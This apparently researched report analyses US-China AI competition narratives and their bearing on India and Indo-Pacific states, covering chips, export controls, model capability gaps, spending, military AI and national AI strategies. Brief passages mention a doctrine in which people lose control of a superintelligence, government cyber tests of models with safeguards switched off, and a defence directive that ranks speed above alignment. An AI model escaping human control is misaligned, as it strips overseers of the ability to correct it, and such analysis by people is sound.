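# AI competition narratives in the United States, India and the Indo-Pacific

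## Background: the countries, the technology and the balance at the end of 2026

A race narrative is an account of AI development as a contest between states that one of them will win. Politicians, company heads and newspapers nearly always describe the contest as one between the United States and China, but they mean quite different things by "race". These accounts have practical effects, as governments cite them when they restrict chip exports, subsidise data centres, choose alliances and decide how much safety regulation to impose.

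India and the countries to its east hear both the American and the Chinese accounts of the AI competition. Most of them buy AI services from US companies and trade heavily with China, and none of them builds the leading models. Their freedom to make their own choices about AI depends on who makes the chips, where the data centres are, who holds the finished model, and how far the second-best supplier is behind the best.

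### How a frontier model reaches its users

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set through training. They feed the model an enormous quantity of text, have it repeatedly predict the next word or part of a word, and adjust the numbers slightly after every batch to improve its predictions. A second stage, called post-training, makes the model useful. The model works through tasks, people or software grade the results, and the developers adjust the numbers again to favour the answers that scored well.

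Both stages use compute, the processing capacity of advanced chips in data centres. A large training run can use tens of thousands of chips for months. The chips draw so much electricity that the industry measures data centres in gigawatts. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Running a finished model also takes chips. The developer keeps the model file on its own servers or on those of a cloud company, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, that rents out computing. When a bank in Mumbai asks the model a question, the model computes the answer in a data centre, often in another country. Because the bank never holds the model, the supplier can end the service within hours by closing accounts or blocking a country. A government with authority over the supplier can order it to do so, as the US government did in June 2026 with two frontier models.

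The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file containing its weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and adapt the model. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights on 4 November (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). After that day Moonshot could no longer withdraw the model from everyone, because other people had copies. It can still stop publishing successors, and old models lose their value quickly in this field.

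Downloading a model does not remove the need for hardware either. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, the entire memory of about twenty Nvidia H200 chips, and serving users takes more. A ministry or a large bank can manage that, but a small firm will usually rent the machines. So a country that moves from a hosted model to an open-weight one still depends on whoever sells it chips, though this dependence is milder because installed chips normally keep working when a supplier stops selling new ones.

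### Who makes the chips

No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models, and Google and Amazon design some of their own. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of them. Its factories need lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with ultraviolet light, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the most advanced kind. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply the fast memory that sits beside each processor. Japanese companies provide much of the remaining equipment and many of the chemicals.

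The US share of this chain is mostly chip design, the software for designing chips, and several kinds of factory equipment. That has been enough to give the US a very long reach through its export controls, which are rules that forbid or license the transfer of goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Since October 2022 Washington has asserted authority over advanced chips that foreign factories make with US technology, and has used it to keep the best ones out of China. China has its own chip designers, chiefly Huawei, and a manufacturer, SMIC. But SMIC lacks ASML's best machines, and Chinese AI companies still want more and better chips than it can make.

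Chinese companies make up for their shortage of computing power partly with older Nvidia chips that Washington allows them to buy, and partly by renting capacity. In September 2026, Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* reported that chip supply was improving, with SMIC delivering more and access to Nvidia's H200 apparently getting easier. Renting had also become a large business. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) forecast that the data-centre capacity big Chinese cloud companies lease abroad would double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly four gigawatts.

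In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, most of them in Southeast Asia. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), Tencent was considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. The AI company Z.AI had already fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot warned that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year.

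### How far behind the Chinese models are

Three US companies lead at the end of 2026: Anthropic with Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra and Google with Gemini 4. The best open-weight model is China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models trail the leaders. It uses the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index v1, which puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level that Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before. The best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by 177 days, so a government that wants to run a strong model on its own machines can get a better one from China than from the United States.

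Three months is at the low end of measured lags, and the figure varies from day to day, growing by a day every day until the next strong release. On 4 November, when Kimi's weights came out, Raschka's count was 64 days. Using its own Epoch Capabilities Index, the research institute Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months, and that every model at the frontier in that time was American. In a separate comparison of models from any country, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) placed DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by then, about eight months behind the leading US models.

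Some of that spread comes from the choice of model and month, and some probably comes from the tests. CAISI included two benchmarks with questions that it had good reason to think no developer had trained on. A model trained on public test questions will do worse on those two benchmarks than on the ones it has seen.

The kind of task matters at least as much. Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 16 July 2026. Two days later Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described the US lead as "all but erased", citing tests of front-end coding, which produces what visitors to a website see. Within the week the British and US government evaluators had tested the model's hacking ability, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a much larger gap. On average Kimi K3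 completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, while the best US models completed 28.5. Given 41 flaws in a browser component to exploit, it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average. The evaluators had switched off system-level safeguards on the US models, and they tested Kimi K3 on only a small set of tasks. Still, a gap of that size is hard to attribute to test conditions, and it is consistent with a near-tie in web design.

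Commentators often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported a difference of 2.7 percent between the top US and Chinese models, citing Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3 percent, the lowest on record. But a percentage difference in test scores depends on how the test-maker built the scale. The difference between 368 and 337 on the Progress Index can be given as 8 percent or as 93 days. Months are the better unit for someone deciding what to buy, because the buyer can ask whether the best model from a few months ago would be good enough.

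The true gap could be larger than three months for two reasons. First, these comparisons use only publicly available models, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Second, Kimi K3.1 Pro came out before the November limits on rented chips could have had much effect, so its lag reflects a supply of compute that Chinese companies may no longer have in 2027. However, China does not rely on one company. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three US frontier companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. DeepSeek, for example, was little known outside the field before its success wiped about a trillion dollars off US technology shares in early 2025.

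### Money and data centres

The gap in spending is far wider than the gap in capability. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the forecasts for 2026 that the four biggest US spenders gave investors in October: about $220 billion from Amazon, $195 to $205 billion from Google, $170 billion from Microsoft and $135 to $145 billion from Meta. The total is $720 to $740 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). These figures cover all capital spending, including some unrelated to AI. Rhodium Group made a narrower comparison. It expected $139 billion of Chinese spending on AI infrastructure in 2026, double the year before, against around $800 billion of US investment in data centres, a ratio of roughly one to six.

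Spending figures overstate the gap between the United States and China because China builds more cheaply, as Goldman Sachs analysts pointed out in a note carried by Wallstreetcn's *AI大战*. They added that the Chinese state pays for much of what US companies pay for themselves, including a planned 2 trillion yuan (about $300 billion) for computing networks between 2026 and 2030. They estimated that China's installed data-centre capacity had reached 60 percent of the US level by the middle of 2025. Everlyn and colleagues, who track individual buildings, put capacity at the end of 2026 at 56 gigawatts in the United States and a little over 24 in China, or 43 percent of the US level. They warn that published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of fifteen, so neither percentage is very reliable.

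China's share of usable compute is probably lower than its share of data-centre power, because many of its data centres predate the AI boom and stand partly empty, and those that run AI often have to use weaker chips. China has an easier time with electricity. Everlyn and colleagues describe 100-megawatt sites being built in under twelve months, with few power shortages or protests.

Finance limits AI firms in both China and the United States. Rhodium Group found that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 16 billion yuan more than their businesses brought in during the first half of 2026. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes the founder of DeepSeek: "We simply can't afford to train the largest models". The four US companies in Fitzgerald's count still had $62 billion left after their spending over twelve months, but that was 70 percent less than a year before. US firms can also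 borrow on a huge bond market, which Chinese AI firms have not yet tapped.

### The Indo-Pacific and six places in it

Marine biologists had long used "Indo-Pacific" for the warm seas between East Africa and Polynesia, and the German geopolitical writer Karl Haushofer gave it a political sense in the 1920s. Its current political use dates from 2007, when Gurpreet Khurana, an Indian naval officer, used it in an article on Indian and Japanese sea lanes. Later that year Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, told the Indian parliament that the Indian and Pacific oceans were coming together. Australia adopted the term in its 2013 defence white paper, Abe made a "free and open Indo-Pacific" Japanese policy in 2016, and the United States renamed its Pacific Command the Indo-Pacific Command in 2018.

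The older term, "Asia-Pacific", put China near the middle of the map and usually left India off it. The newer term, "Indo-Pacific", brings in India as a counterweight to China, and Beijing objects to it for that reason. In 2018 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, compared the idea to sea foam that would soon disperse, and Chinese officials still prefer "Asia-Pacific". Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, has attacked the newer term as a device for containing China. Other governments use it but try to make it less confrontational. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said in 2018 that India did not see the Indo-Pacific as a club of limited members, and the Southeast Asian states adopted an "outlook" in 2019 that stresses inclusion.

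Outside China, the whole of the Asia-Pacific has about 15 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the count by Everlyn and colleagues, roughly a quarter of the US figure. Its governments bring very different things to the table:

- India has a vast number of software engineers and AI users, no production of advanced AI chips, and a long-standing policy of strategic autonomy, which means working with rival powers without binding itself to either.
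- Japan, a US treaty ally, sells equipment and materials that chip factories elsewhere cannot easily replace, and is paying to bring advanced chip-making back home.
- South Korea, also a treaty ally, makes most of the world's fast memory for AI chips and has companies that train large models of their own.
- Taiwan manufactures the chips on which both the US lead and much of China's progress rest, while Beijing claims the island as its territory.
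- Singapore is the region's business and data-centre hub, short of land and power, and hosts US and Chinese technology companies side by side.
- Australia, another US ally, offers minerals, land and energy for data centres and buys its frontier models from US companies.

### Dates

- October 2022: The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- January 2025: The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips; the Trump administration announces its withdrawal in May.
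- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its open-weight model R1.
- July 2025: The Trump administration publishes *America's AI Action Plan*.
- December 2025: The United States and partner governments launch Pax Silica, a grouping on AI and chip supply chains; India joins in February 2026.
- June 2026: A US order cuts foreigners off from two frontier models.
- July 2026: Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.
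- November 2026: The US Commerce Department tightens limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced Nvidia chips abroad.

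## What people mean by an AI race

At the end of 2026 the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by between three and eight months. How much that matters depends on what the two countries are racing for. If whoever first builds a certain kind of AI will permanently dominate everyone else, a lead of a few months could be decisive. It matters little if the goal is a more productive economy, since most companies need years to make good use of a new technology. People who hold these two views both speak of an AI race, so they easily misunderstand each other.

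Hardly anyone says where the race ends. Governments and companies are investing as if the winner will shape the rest of the century, but *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that none of them has a clear picture of what winning would mean. "Race" has at least five meanings in this debate, and three of them have no end point.

| Meaning | Rivals | Prize | Finish line | Sign of a lead | Policy it favours |
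|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to AGI | A few US and Chinese developers and the governments behind them | Lasting dominance over all rivals | AI that can improve AI without people | Months between the best models; compute for training | Speed at home; keeping chips and model files from rivals |
| Arms race | Armed forces that may fight each other | Military superiority | None | Weapons in service; results in war | Matching the rival's build-up, or agreeing on limits |
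| Market race | Sellers of chips, cloud services and models | Revenue and dependent customers | None | Market shares abroad | Selling as widely as possible |
| Adoption race | Whole economies | Productivity | None | Use of AI by ordinary firms; output per worker | Training, electricity and cheap models from any source |
| Prestige contest | Governments in front of an audience | Standing | Any "first" that the audience accepts | Headlines; imitation by other countries | Flagship models, summits and records |

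### The race to AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Some experts expect that whoever first builds AGI, or the superintelligence they think will soon follow, will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to secure lasting dominance over all rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine and sorts the rest of expert opinion into two groups. Under the extinction doctrine, people lose control of a superintelligence no matter who builds it, so everyone loses. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much of the work people do now but leaves the economy and the balance of power between states recognisable.

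Only the dominance doctrine describes a race that somebody wins outright. Its proponents argue that once AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, progress will no longer depend on the speed of human researchers, and the leader will extend its lead. The leader would then use the same systems to develop weapons, such as drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, and missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. With these, it could shut down every rival programme, by force or by threat.

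Exponential growth alone does not make a follower fall further behind in time, but faster growth can widen the gap in capability. Suppose that capability, on some scale, doubles every six months and that the rival repeats each step three months later. The leader is then always about 1.4 times as capable. If AI speeds up research until capability doubles every month, and the rival still follows three months later, the leader is eight times as capable. The claim that the leader pulls away therefore depends on how much AI can speed up research and on whether the rival can keep up with the new pace. Slow experiments and chip shortages could hold the leader back, while copying or theft could shorten the rival's delay.

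The argument is weakest where it moves from software to conquest. Even with an eightfold lead, the leader would need new hardware to disarm a nuclear power, and factories take time to build. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote at length, expects robot factories to produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, which assumes explosive growth in industry as well as in research. A rival who believed him would also have a strong reason to strike before the leader finished. Some strategists have based a deterrence scheme on this incentive, in which each side threatens the other's AI infrastructure so that neither rushes to build superintelligence. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, traces the scheme to the Cold War logic of mutual assured destruction.

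If the dominance doctrine is right, though, a lead is worth almost any sacrifice, and compute is the obvious thing to keep from a rival. The United States is far ahead in compute, with about three-quarters of the world's AI-ready computing performance to China's 15 percent, according to 2025 estimates cited in *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026). It is disputed whether Beijing is even trying to reach AGI first.

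Amadori and colleagues concede that many experts do not fit a single category. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies may be able to turn superiority in AI into a durable advantage, but he has also put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 percent. Several of the paper's authors belong to ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, and the paper ends by calling for international limits. The paper's classification seems fair, since quotations support it. But most of the people quoted are Western researchers and executives, so it is a poor guide to what officials in Beijing or New Delhi believe.

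### Arms races in the strict sense

In an arms race, strictly defined, armed forces acquire weapons because their opponents are doing so. Scholars tend not to use the term for AI as a whole. Their main reason, according to Hatz's review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, is that AI is a general-purpose technology, usually compared to electricity, and not a particular weapon. A country that buys missiles makes its neighbour less safe, and the neighbour can count them and buy more of its own, whereas better hospital software threatens nobody and the neighbour can buy it too. It is also hard to imagine a treaty capping a technology found in every office the way one can cap the number of warheads.

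Hatz cites only two works directly for this agreement among scholars, so it is safer to call the view common than settled. The view is convincing, but it does not refute the dominance doctrine, because a general-purpose technology could still give its first owner overwhelming power. The same scholars also accept that military uses of AI could produce a separate arms race.

The Pentagon already writes as if it were in an AI race. In January 2026, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy for an "AI-first" fighting force. He wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and he told officials to treat delay as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning models that do not quite do what their users intend. A 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but that wording does not oblige a person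 to approve each strike.

Chinese documents are less specific but indicate the same direction. The 2019 defence white paper describes "intelligent warfare" as being on the horizon, and in 2022 Xi Jinping promised the Communist Party's congress faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces. In a working paper for UN talks that year, China proposed banning autonomous weapons that have five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts and that it learns new functions by itself, beyond what people expect. Few generals would want such a weapon, so a ban that narrow would restrict China very little.

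India's armed forces adopted guidelines in 2024 for judging whether AI systems are reliable, safe, transparent, fair and respectful of privacy, and in its 2025 equipment road map the defence ministry asked industry for autonomous drones. Funding has been small. In 2019 the ministry set aside 100 crore rupees a year, about $12 million, for a new defence AI agency. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, about a thousand times as much, and that gap is too large to be explained by differences in what the two figures cover.

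Documents like these show ambition, but an arms race also requires each side to react to the other. The best evidence of such reactions concerns drones. When the Pentagon launched a programme in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, officials openly described it as a response to China's advantage in numbers. India and Pakistan attacked each other with large numbers of drones in May 2025, and both have been buying more since. People rarely mention the India-Pakistan rivalry when they talk about "the" AI race, although it is probably the more pressing of the two for Indian planners.

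Späth reports that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, helped planners select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026, and that US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days. In an earlier test, a 20-person cell using Maven worked as fast as the 2,000-person cell of the 2003 Iraq war. These figures measure speed and volume, not whether the targets were the right ones. Maven also ran on Claude, a commercial model that offices use to draft letters, so general-purpose technology is harder to separate from weapons in practice than the scholars suggest.

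Allies can compete in an AI race together. In April 2023, the members of AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, tested a mixed group of drones and ground vehicles in England. They exchanged target-recognition models and retrained them while the drones were in the air. They have also agreed to run common algorithms on their P-8A patrol aircraft, which drop floating sensors to listen for submarines. Australia builds no frontier model, but the partnership gives it a share in military AI systems that it could not easily run alone.

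The alternative to matching a rival is to agree on limits, and India's position on doing so has shifted. In 2023 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The United Nations recorded 164 votes in favour and 5 against, from India, Belarus, Mali, Niger and Russia. India abstained in 2024. *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING)* (2024), from its Permanent Mission, argued that experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) were already dealing with the subject. In 2025 India voted in favour. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) gives the result as 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a text that includes a warning about "the risk of an emerging arms race".

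India's policy has probably changed less than its votes. The Permanent Mission of India's *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING)* (2025) thanks the sponsors for accommodating Indian concerns and repeats that the CCW is the right forum. The 2025 resolution asks the CCW to finish its work on the elements of an agreement. Days after the vote, *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (2025), from the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, still placed India "on the fence" between supporters and opponents of a binding treaty. In 2023, India had also stayed out of the US-led declaration on military AI and the call to action from a summit in The Hague.

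Indian officials regard a treaty on autonomous weapons as premature and existing humanitarian law as adequate. Their reasoning, as set out in Carnegie Endowment (2024), is that the law judges weapons by their effects, whatever technology they use. Lasers are legal in war, for example, but a protocol to the CCW forbids lasers that blind. This example seems to support the other side, because states wrote a binding rule for that one weapon instead of relying on general law, and supporters of a treaty want the same for autonomous weapons. India may simply want to avoid restrictions on its forces until they have caught up with China's.

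The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decides by consensus, so one member can hold up the rest. When its Geneva talks on autonomous weapons came to a decision in November 2026, most states favoured a binding agreement, but the countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the 128 member countries will keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). Even then the result may not be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes a diluted text that leaves open the legal force of any future measures.

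### Markets, factories and prestige

The market race is about the technology stack, the layers that an AI service depends on: energy, chips, data centres, cloud, models and applications. A seller who gets in early can be hard to replace. For instance, programmers who have spent years writing software for Nvidia's chips would have a lot of work to do to switch to Huawei's. This dependence earns the seller money and gives its government leverage over the buyer. But nobody wins the market permanently, and a country can lead in one layer while trailing in another. The United States sells far more frontier AI than China, while China gives away the best open-weight models.

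Countries in an adoption race are barely rivals. If Indonesian banks get more out of AI, Vietnamese banks lose nothing directly, and both can use American or Chinese models. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from history that this meaning of "AI race" should be taken most seriously. In his account, the United States overtook its competitors before the First World War by spreading machine-based production through its whole economy. It trained more ordinary engineers than Germany, which had the more brilliant inventions. By that standard, India's millions of software engineers matter more than its lack of a frontier model, provided that its companies use AI.

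Adoption is hard to measure. Späth cites Chinese factories as evidence that AI already changes economic power: a Xiaomi plant that makes a phone every second with almost no workers, and a BYD car that costs 15 percent less to build than a comparable Tesla made in Shanghai. Much of this is industrial robotics, which long predates current AI models. BYD also makes its own batteries and many of its own parts, which lowers its costs with or without AI. The examples show that Chinese manufacturing is formidable, but not how much AI contributes to it.

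Prestige gets less attention than it deserves. Hatz points to a 2022 study by Barnhart of the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union, which emphasises the role of prestige and suggests a parallel with the rivalry over AI. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite and the first person into space, so the United States chose landing people on the Moon as its goal, because it had a chance to do that first. Governments can choose among many goals in AI too, from a top place on a leaderboard to a first national model, and can usually find one within their reach.

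### DeepSeek's R1 and the sale of chips

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It came close to OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier, on tests of mathematics and coding. Anyone could download and use R1. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its base model cost under $6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, salaries and chip purchases.

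People who believe in a race to AGI saw R1 as a warning that the US lead had shrunk to months, but they continued to support export controls. In an essay on R1 that Amadori and colleagues quote, Amodei wrote that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China". He argued that parity would not be enough because China could direct more talent and capital to military uses. Amodei had a commercial interest in this conclusion because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, though his argument does not depend on that interest.

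DeepSeek's release itself changed little in the arms race, which depends more on whether an army can build a model into something useful. Military use came later and drew less attention. In February 2025, Norinco, a Chinese state arms maker, showed a self-driving military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's technology.

The market result was mixed. Developers around the world began to build on R1, a Chinese model, but DeepSeek earned nothing from downloads. Within two weeks, the American cloud providers Microsoft and Amazon were renting R1 to their customers, mostly on Nvidia chips. The release helped adoption in every country where the model was available. Chinese hospitals, carmakers and city governments began using it within weeks, and India's technology minister promised to host it on Indian servers.

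The release of DeepSeek's R1 model brought it great prestige. The American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and ten days after the release India announced that it would develop its own foundation model. A technical account that treats R1 as a continuation of the existing trend of falling costs can be accurate without explaining why governments reacted as they did.

The meanings divide more sharply over the sale of advanced chips to China, because they imply conflicting policies. In a race to AGI, every chip sold is a loss because it adds to China's capacity for training. In the market race, sales can help the United States, since Nvidia earns money to spend on its next design, Chinese programmers keep writing software for American hardware, and Huawei loses customers it needs in order to improve. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made this argument many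 times, again with an obvious interest. In the arms race, who gets the chips matters more than how many are sold, since many military uses need only a modest quantity.

Washington's limits on rented chips in November 2026 may bear out both camps' predictions. Moonshot's releases may slow down, as supporters of denial would expect, and Tencent may buy more from Chinese suppliers, as supporters of selling would expect. Sales figures can't settle whether a delay of some months is worth a lost market, because that depends on how likely the dominance doctrine is to be right. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed, so the dependence that Huang wants to preserve may not last whatever the United States does.

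### One contest or several

Two papers from the summer of 2026 argue that it is a mistake to treat AI competition as a single race, and they divide it differently. *Chips, Code, and Control* (Abhivardhan and Panda, 2026) separates the contest over chips from the contest over AI ecosystems (data, cloud services, models and talent). It argues that governments can block chips at ports or factories much more easily than they can restrict code, data and people, so the chip war escalates while AI stays partly open. It concludes that states need two kinds of diplomacy: direct bargaining between governments over chips, and talks about AI that include companies and academics, because most of the AI expertise is private.

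Abhivardhan and Panda see an opening in this for India and other middle powers, states with influence but without the means to lead in frontier AI alone. A country with no advanced chip factories can still shape the rules for data and the standards by which AI systems exchange information. India has some experience with this, since companies that use its publicly designed digital infrastructure already have to accept set terms. Abhivardhan and Panda also want the region to pool its compute.

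The division describes much real behaviour. A state can join a US-led group on chip security and let its companies use Chinese cloud services, and open-weight models cross borders that chips cannot. But Abhivardhan and Panda also claim that the power of algorithmic networks "operates completely independently of the physical hardware layer", which other parts of their paper contradict. They warn that a foreign platform can cut off access and cripple an economy without a physical embargo. The platform has that power because it owns the machines and the customer does not. A plan to pool compute would also be pointless if hardware did not matter. Their example of a neutral regional alternative, the data centres on the coast of Andhra Pradesh, includes a $15 billion project by Google.

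Events have also blurred the distinction between the two contests. The US order of June 2026 withheld two models from foreigners, much as earlier rules had withheld chips. The November rules reached Chinese companies through the data centres they rent, which are part of both contests. Separate negotiations may still make sense, because chips and data law require different expertise. But a government that plans for the two separately could lose one because of a dispute over the other.

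Späth calls the race between the United States and China "genuinely first-past-the-post", with the loss from coming second compounding over time. In his view, no other state can control every layer of the stack, so the rest can realistically only choose between forms of dependence and try to get good terms. A buyer can bargain where a few suppliers compete, as in cloud computing, but must accept the terms or go without where there is only one supplier, as with the most advanced lithography machines.

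Späth thinks a rubber-band effect makes this bearable. When a leading company pulls ahead with a new model, open models catch up within three to six months. One cause is distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Most of what a government wants from AI, from logistics to tax administration, does not need the best model, so second-tier states can get by with models they can download. Späth describes the catch-up as a pattern of the recent past, not a law, and warns that states relying on it would be stranded if distillation stopped working.

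This is sound advice for countries such as India or Vietnam, and better than trying to outspend Amazon. His account of the two leaders is weaker because he never identifies what one of them is supposed to reach first. If rivals keep catching up within half a year, as his own evidence suggests, it is hard to see how the loss from being second compounds, unless a threshold like the one in the dominance doctrine lies ahead, and he does not argue for one. Without such a threshold, the United States and China are in a long and serious competition for military strength, markets and productivity, with no point at which either wins.

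His two games are also less separate than he suggests. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so the fallback for second-tier states depends largely on what one of the two main rivals publishes. Beijing could tell those companies to stop publishing, or they could start charging for their best models when they need the money. A country that had planned around free downloads would immediately be set back about three months if it switched to the best American open model, and it would have only one country left to rely on for new ones.

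## What a national AI strategy document does

Governments explain which AI race they think they are in, and what they plan to do about it, mostly in national AI strategies. More than 60 countries had published one by 2025, according to *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025). These documents are easy to quote, but it is hard to judge how firmly they commit a government because they combine features of a law, a budget and a speech. Courts can enforce a law, and a budget allows officials to spend a particular sum in a particular year, but a speech is not binding. A national strategy describes where the government thinks AI is heading, sets goals for the country and lists measures, some already under way and others with no funding or date attached.

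Governments use the label "AI strategy" for very different texts, so the label alone doesn't show how much force a text has. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) examines fourteen documents that the governments of China, the United States, France and Germany issued as AI strategies. They include a speech by the French president, a summary of a White House meeting with industry, and an executive order, which US federal agencies have to obey.

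### Why governments write them

Governments write national AI strategies partly to set priorities internally and decide who is in charge. Zeng (2020) reports in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* that four central agencies in China fought over AI policy. When the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan in 2017, it put the office for carrying out the plan in the Ministry of Science and Technology. One commentator Zeng cites saw the whole plan as that ministry's bid for control.

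Strategies also send signals to people outside the government. Investors read them for hints about where public money will go. After China released its plan, shares in CSG Smart Science & Technology rose by as much as 9.3 percent, Bloomberg reported in *China bets big on artificial intelligence* (2017). Rival governments read strategies too, and they have a reason to take the boldest lines literally, because underestimating a rival usually looks worse afterwards than overestimating one.

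A strategy helps justify spending even when it contains no budget. An official who wants money for a laboratory can point to the sentence that calls for laboratories, and a minister can cite the same sentence to defend the expense in public.

### Making one future seem settled

Bareis and Katzenbach argue that governments also use strategies to turn a vague and disputed technology into a future that seems inevitable, and then help to bring that future about. They build on the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared picture of a desirable society that science and technology are supposed to make possible.

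In a national AI strategy, leaders first describe AI as a revolution, either without precedent or the latest in a line of great ones, which makes it seem inevitable. Then they bring in foreign competitors. A German strategy paper from 2018 warned that in digitalisation "the fast beat the slow", and a country that stands aside seems to risk its prosperity and security. The race narrative thus presents a change that is coming anyway as one the country must hurry towards. Next, leaders stress how uncertain the outcome is and offer to steer it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can stop AI. Finally, they put money, rules and new institutions behind a national version of the future. In these texts, Germany's version centres on manufacturing, France's on humanist values, America's on free enterprise and China's on social order. Companies and universities adjust to the chosen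 version, and changing course becomes difficult, which Bareis and Katzenbach call lock-in.

The paper's quotations are good evidence that four very different governments tell much the same story about AI. The evidence for lock-in is thinner. The paper examines the documents closely but does not trace the spending that followed, so it cannot show that a strategy caused anything that would not have happened without it. It acknowledges this uncertainty, saying that path dependency "might even lead to lock-in effects" and that lawsuits, public resistance or a change of government can derail a strategy. Corporate spending is another possible explanation for why AI now seems inevitable. Four American companies are spending over $700 billion in a single year, mostly in the hope of profit, and they would probably be doing so if no government had ever published a strategy.

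The thesis is better supported in a weaker form, which is that governments that write strategies discuss at length how schools, courts and hospitals should adopt AI, and much less whether they need it. The same mechanism can also work against AI enthusiasts, because stories about the risks of AI can constrain what governments do as well. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) applies the idea of imaginaries to these stories.

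### What counting words can and cannot show

Close reading does not scale well, so researchers who want to compare many countries sort the contents of strategies into categories and count them. Azin and Zandhessami describe their sample as "15-20" national strategies, and their table lists twenty. They used twelve kinds of objective, eight from earlier research and four they found in the documents. Two people coded each document independently, and their agreement was respectable for this kind of work. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.78 for identifying objectives and policy tools and 0.72 for judging how closely the two were connected.

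Economic competitiveness was an objective in 95 percent of the strategies, scientific leadership in 90 percent, ethical or responsible AI in 85 percent and international collaboration in 65 percent. National security was the least common objective with a reported figure, at 45 percent, and was most prominent in the strategies of the United States, China and countries aligned with them. Many governments named ethics as a goal but gave little detail on how they would pursue it. Among the policy tools, research funding appeared in 95 percent of strategies and regulation in 75 percent.

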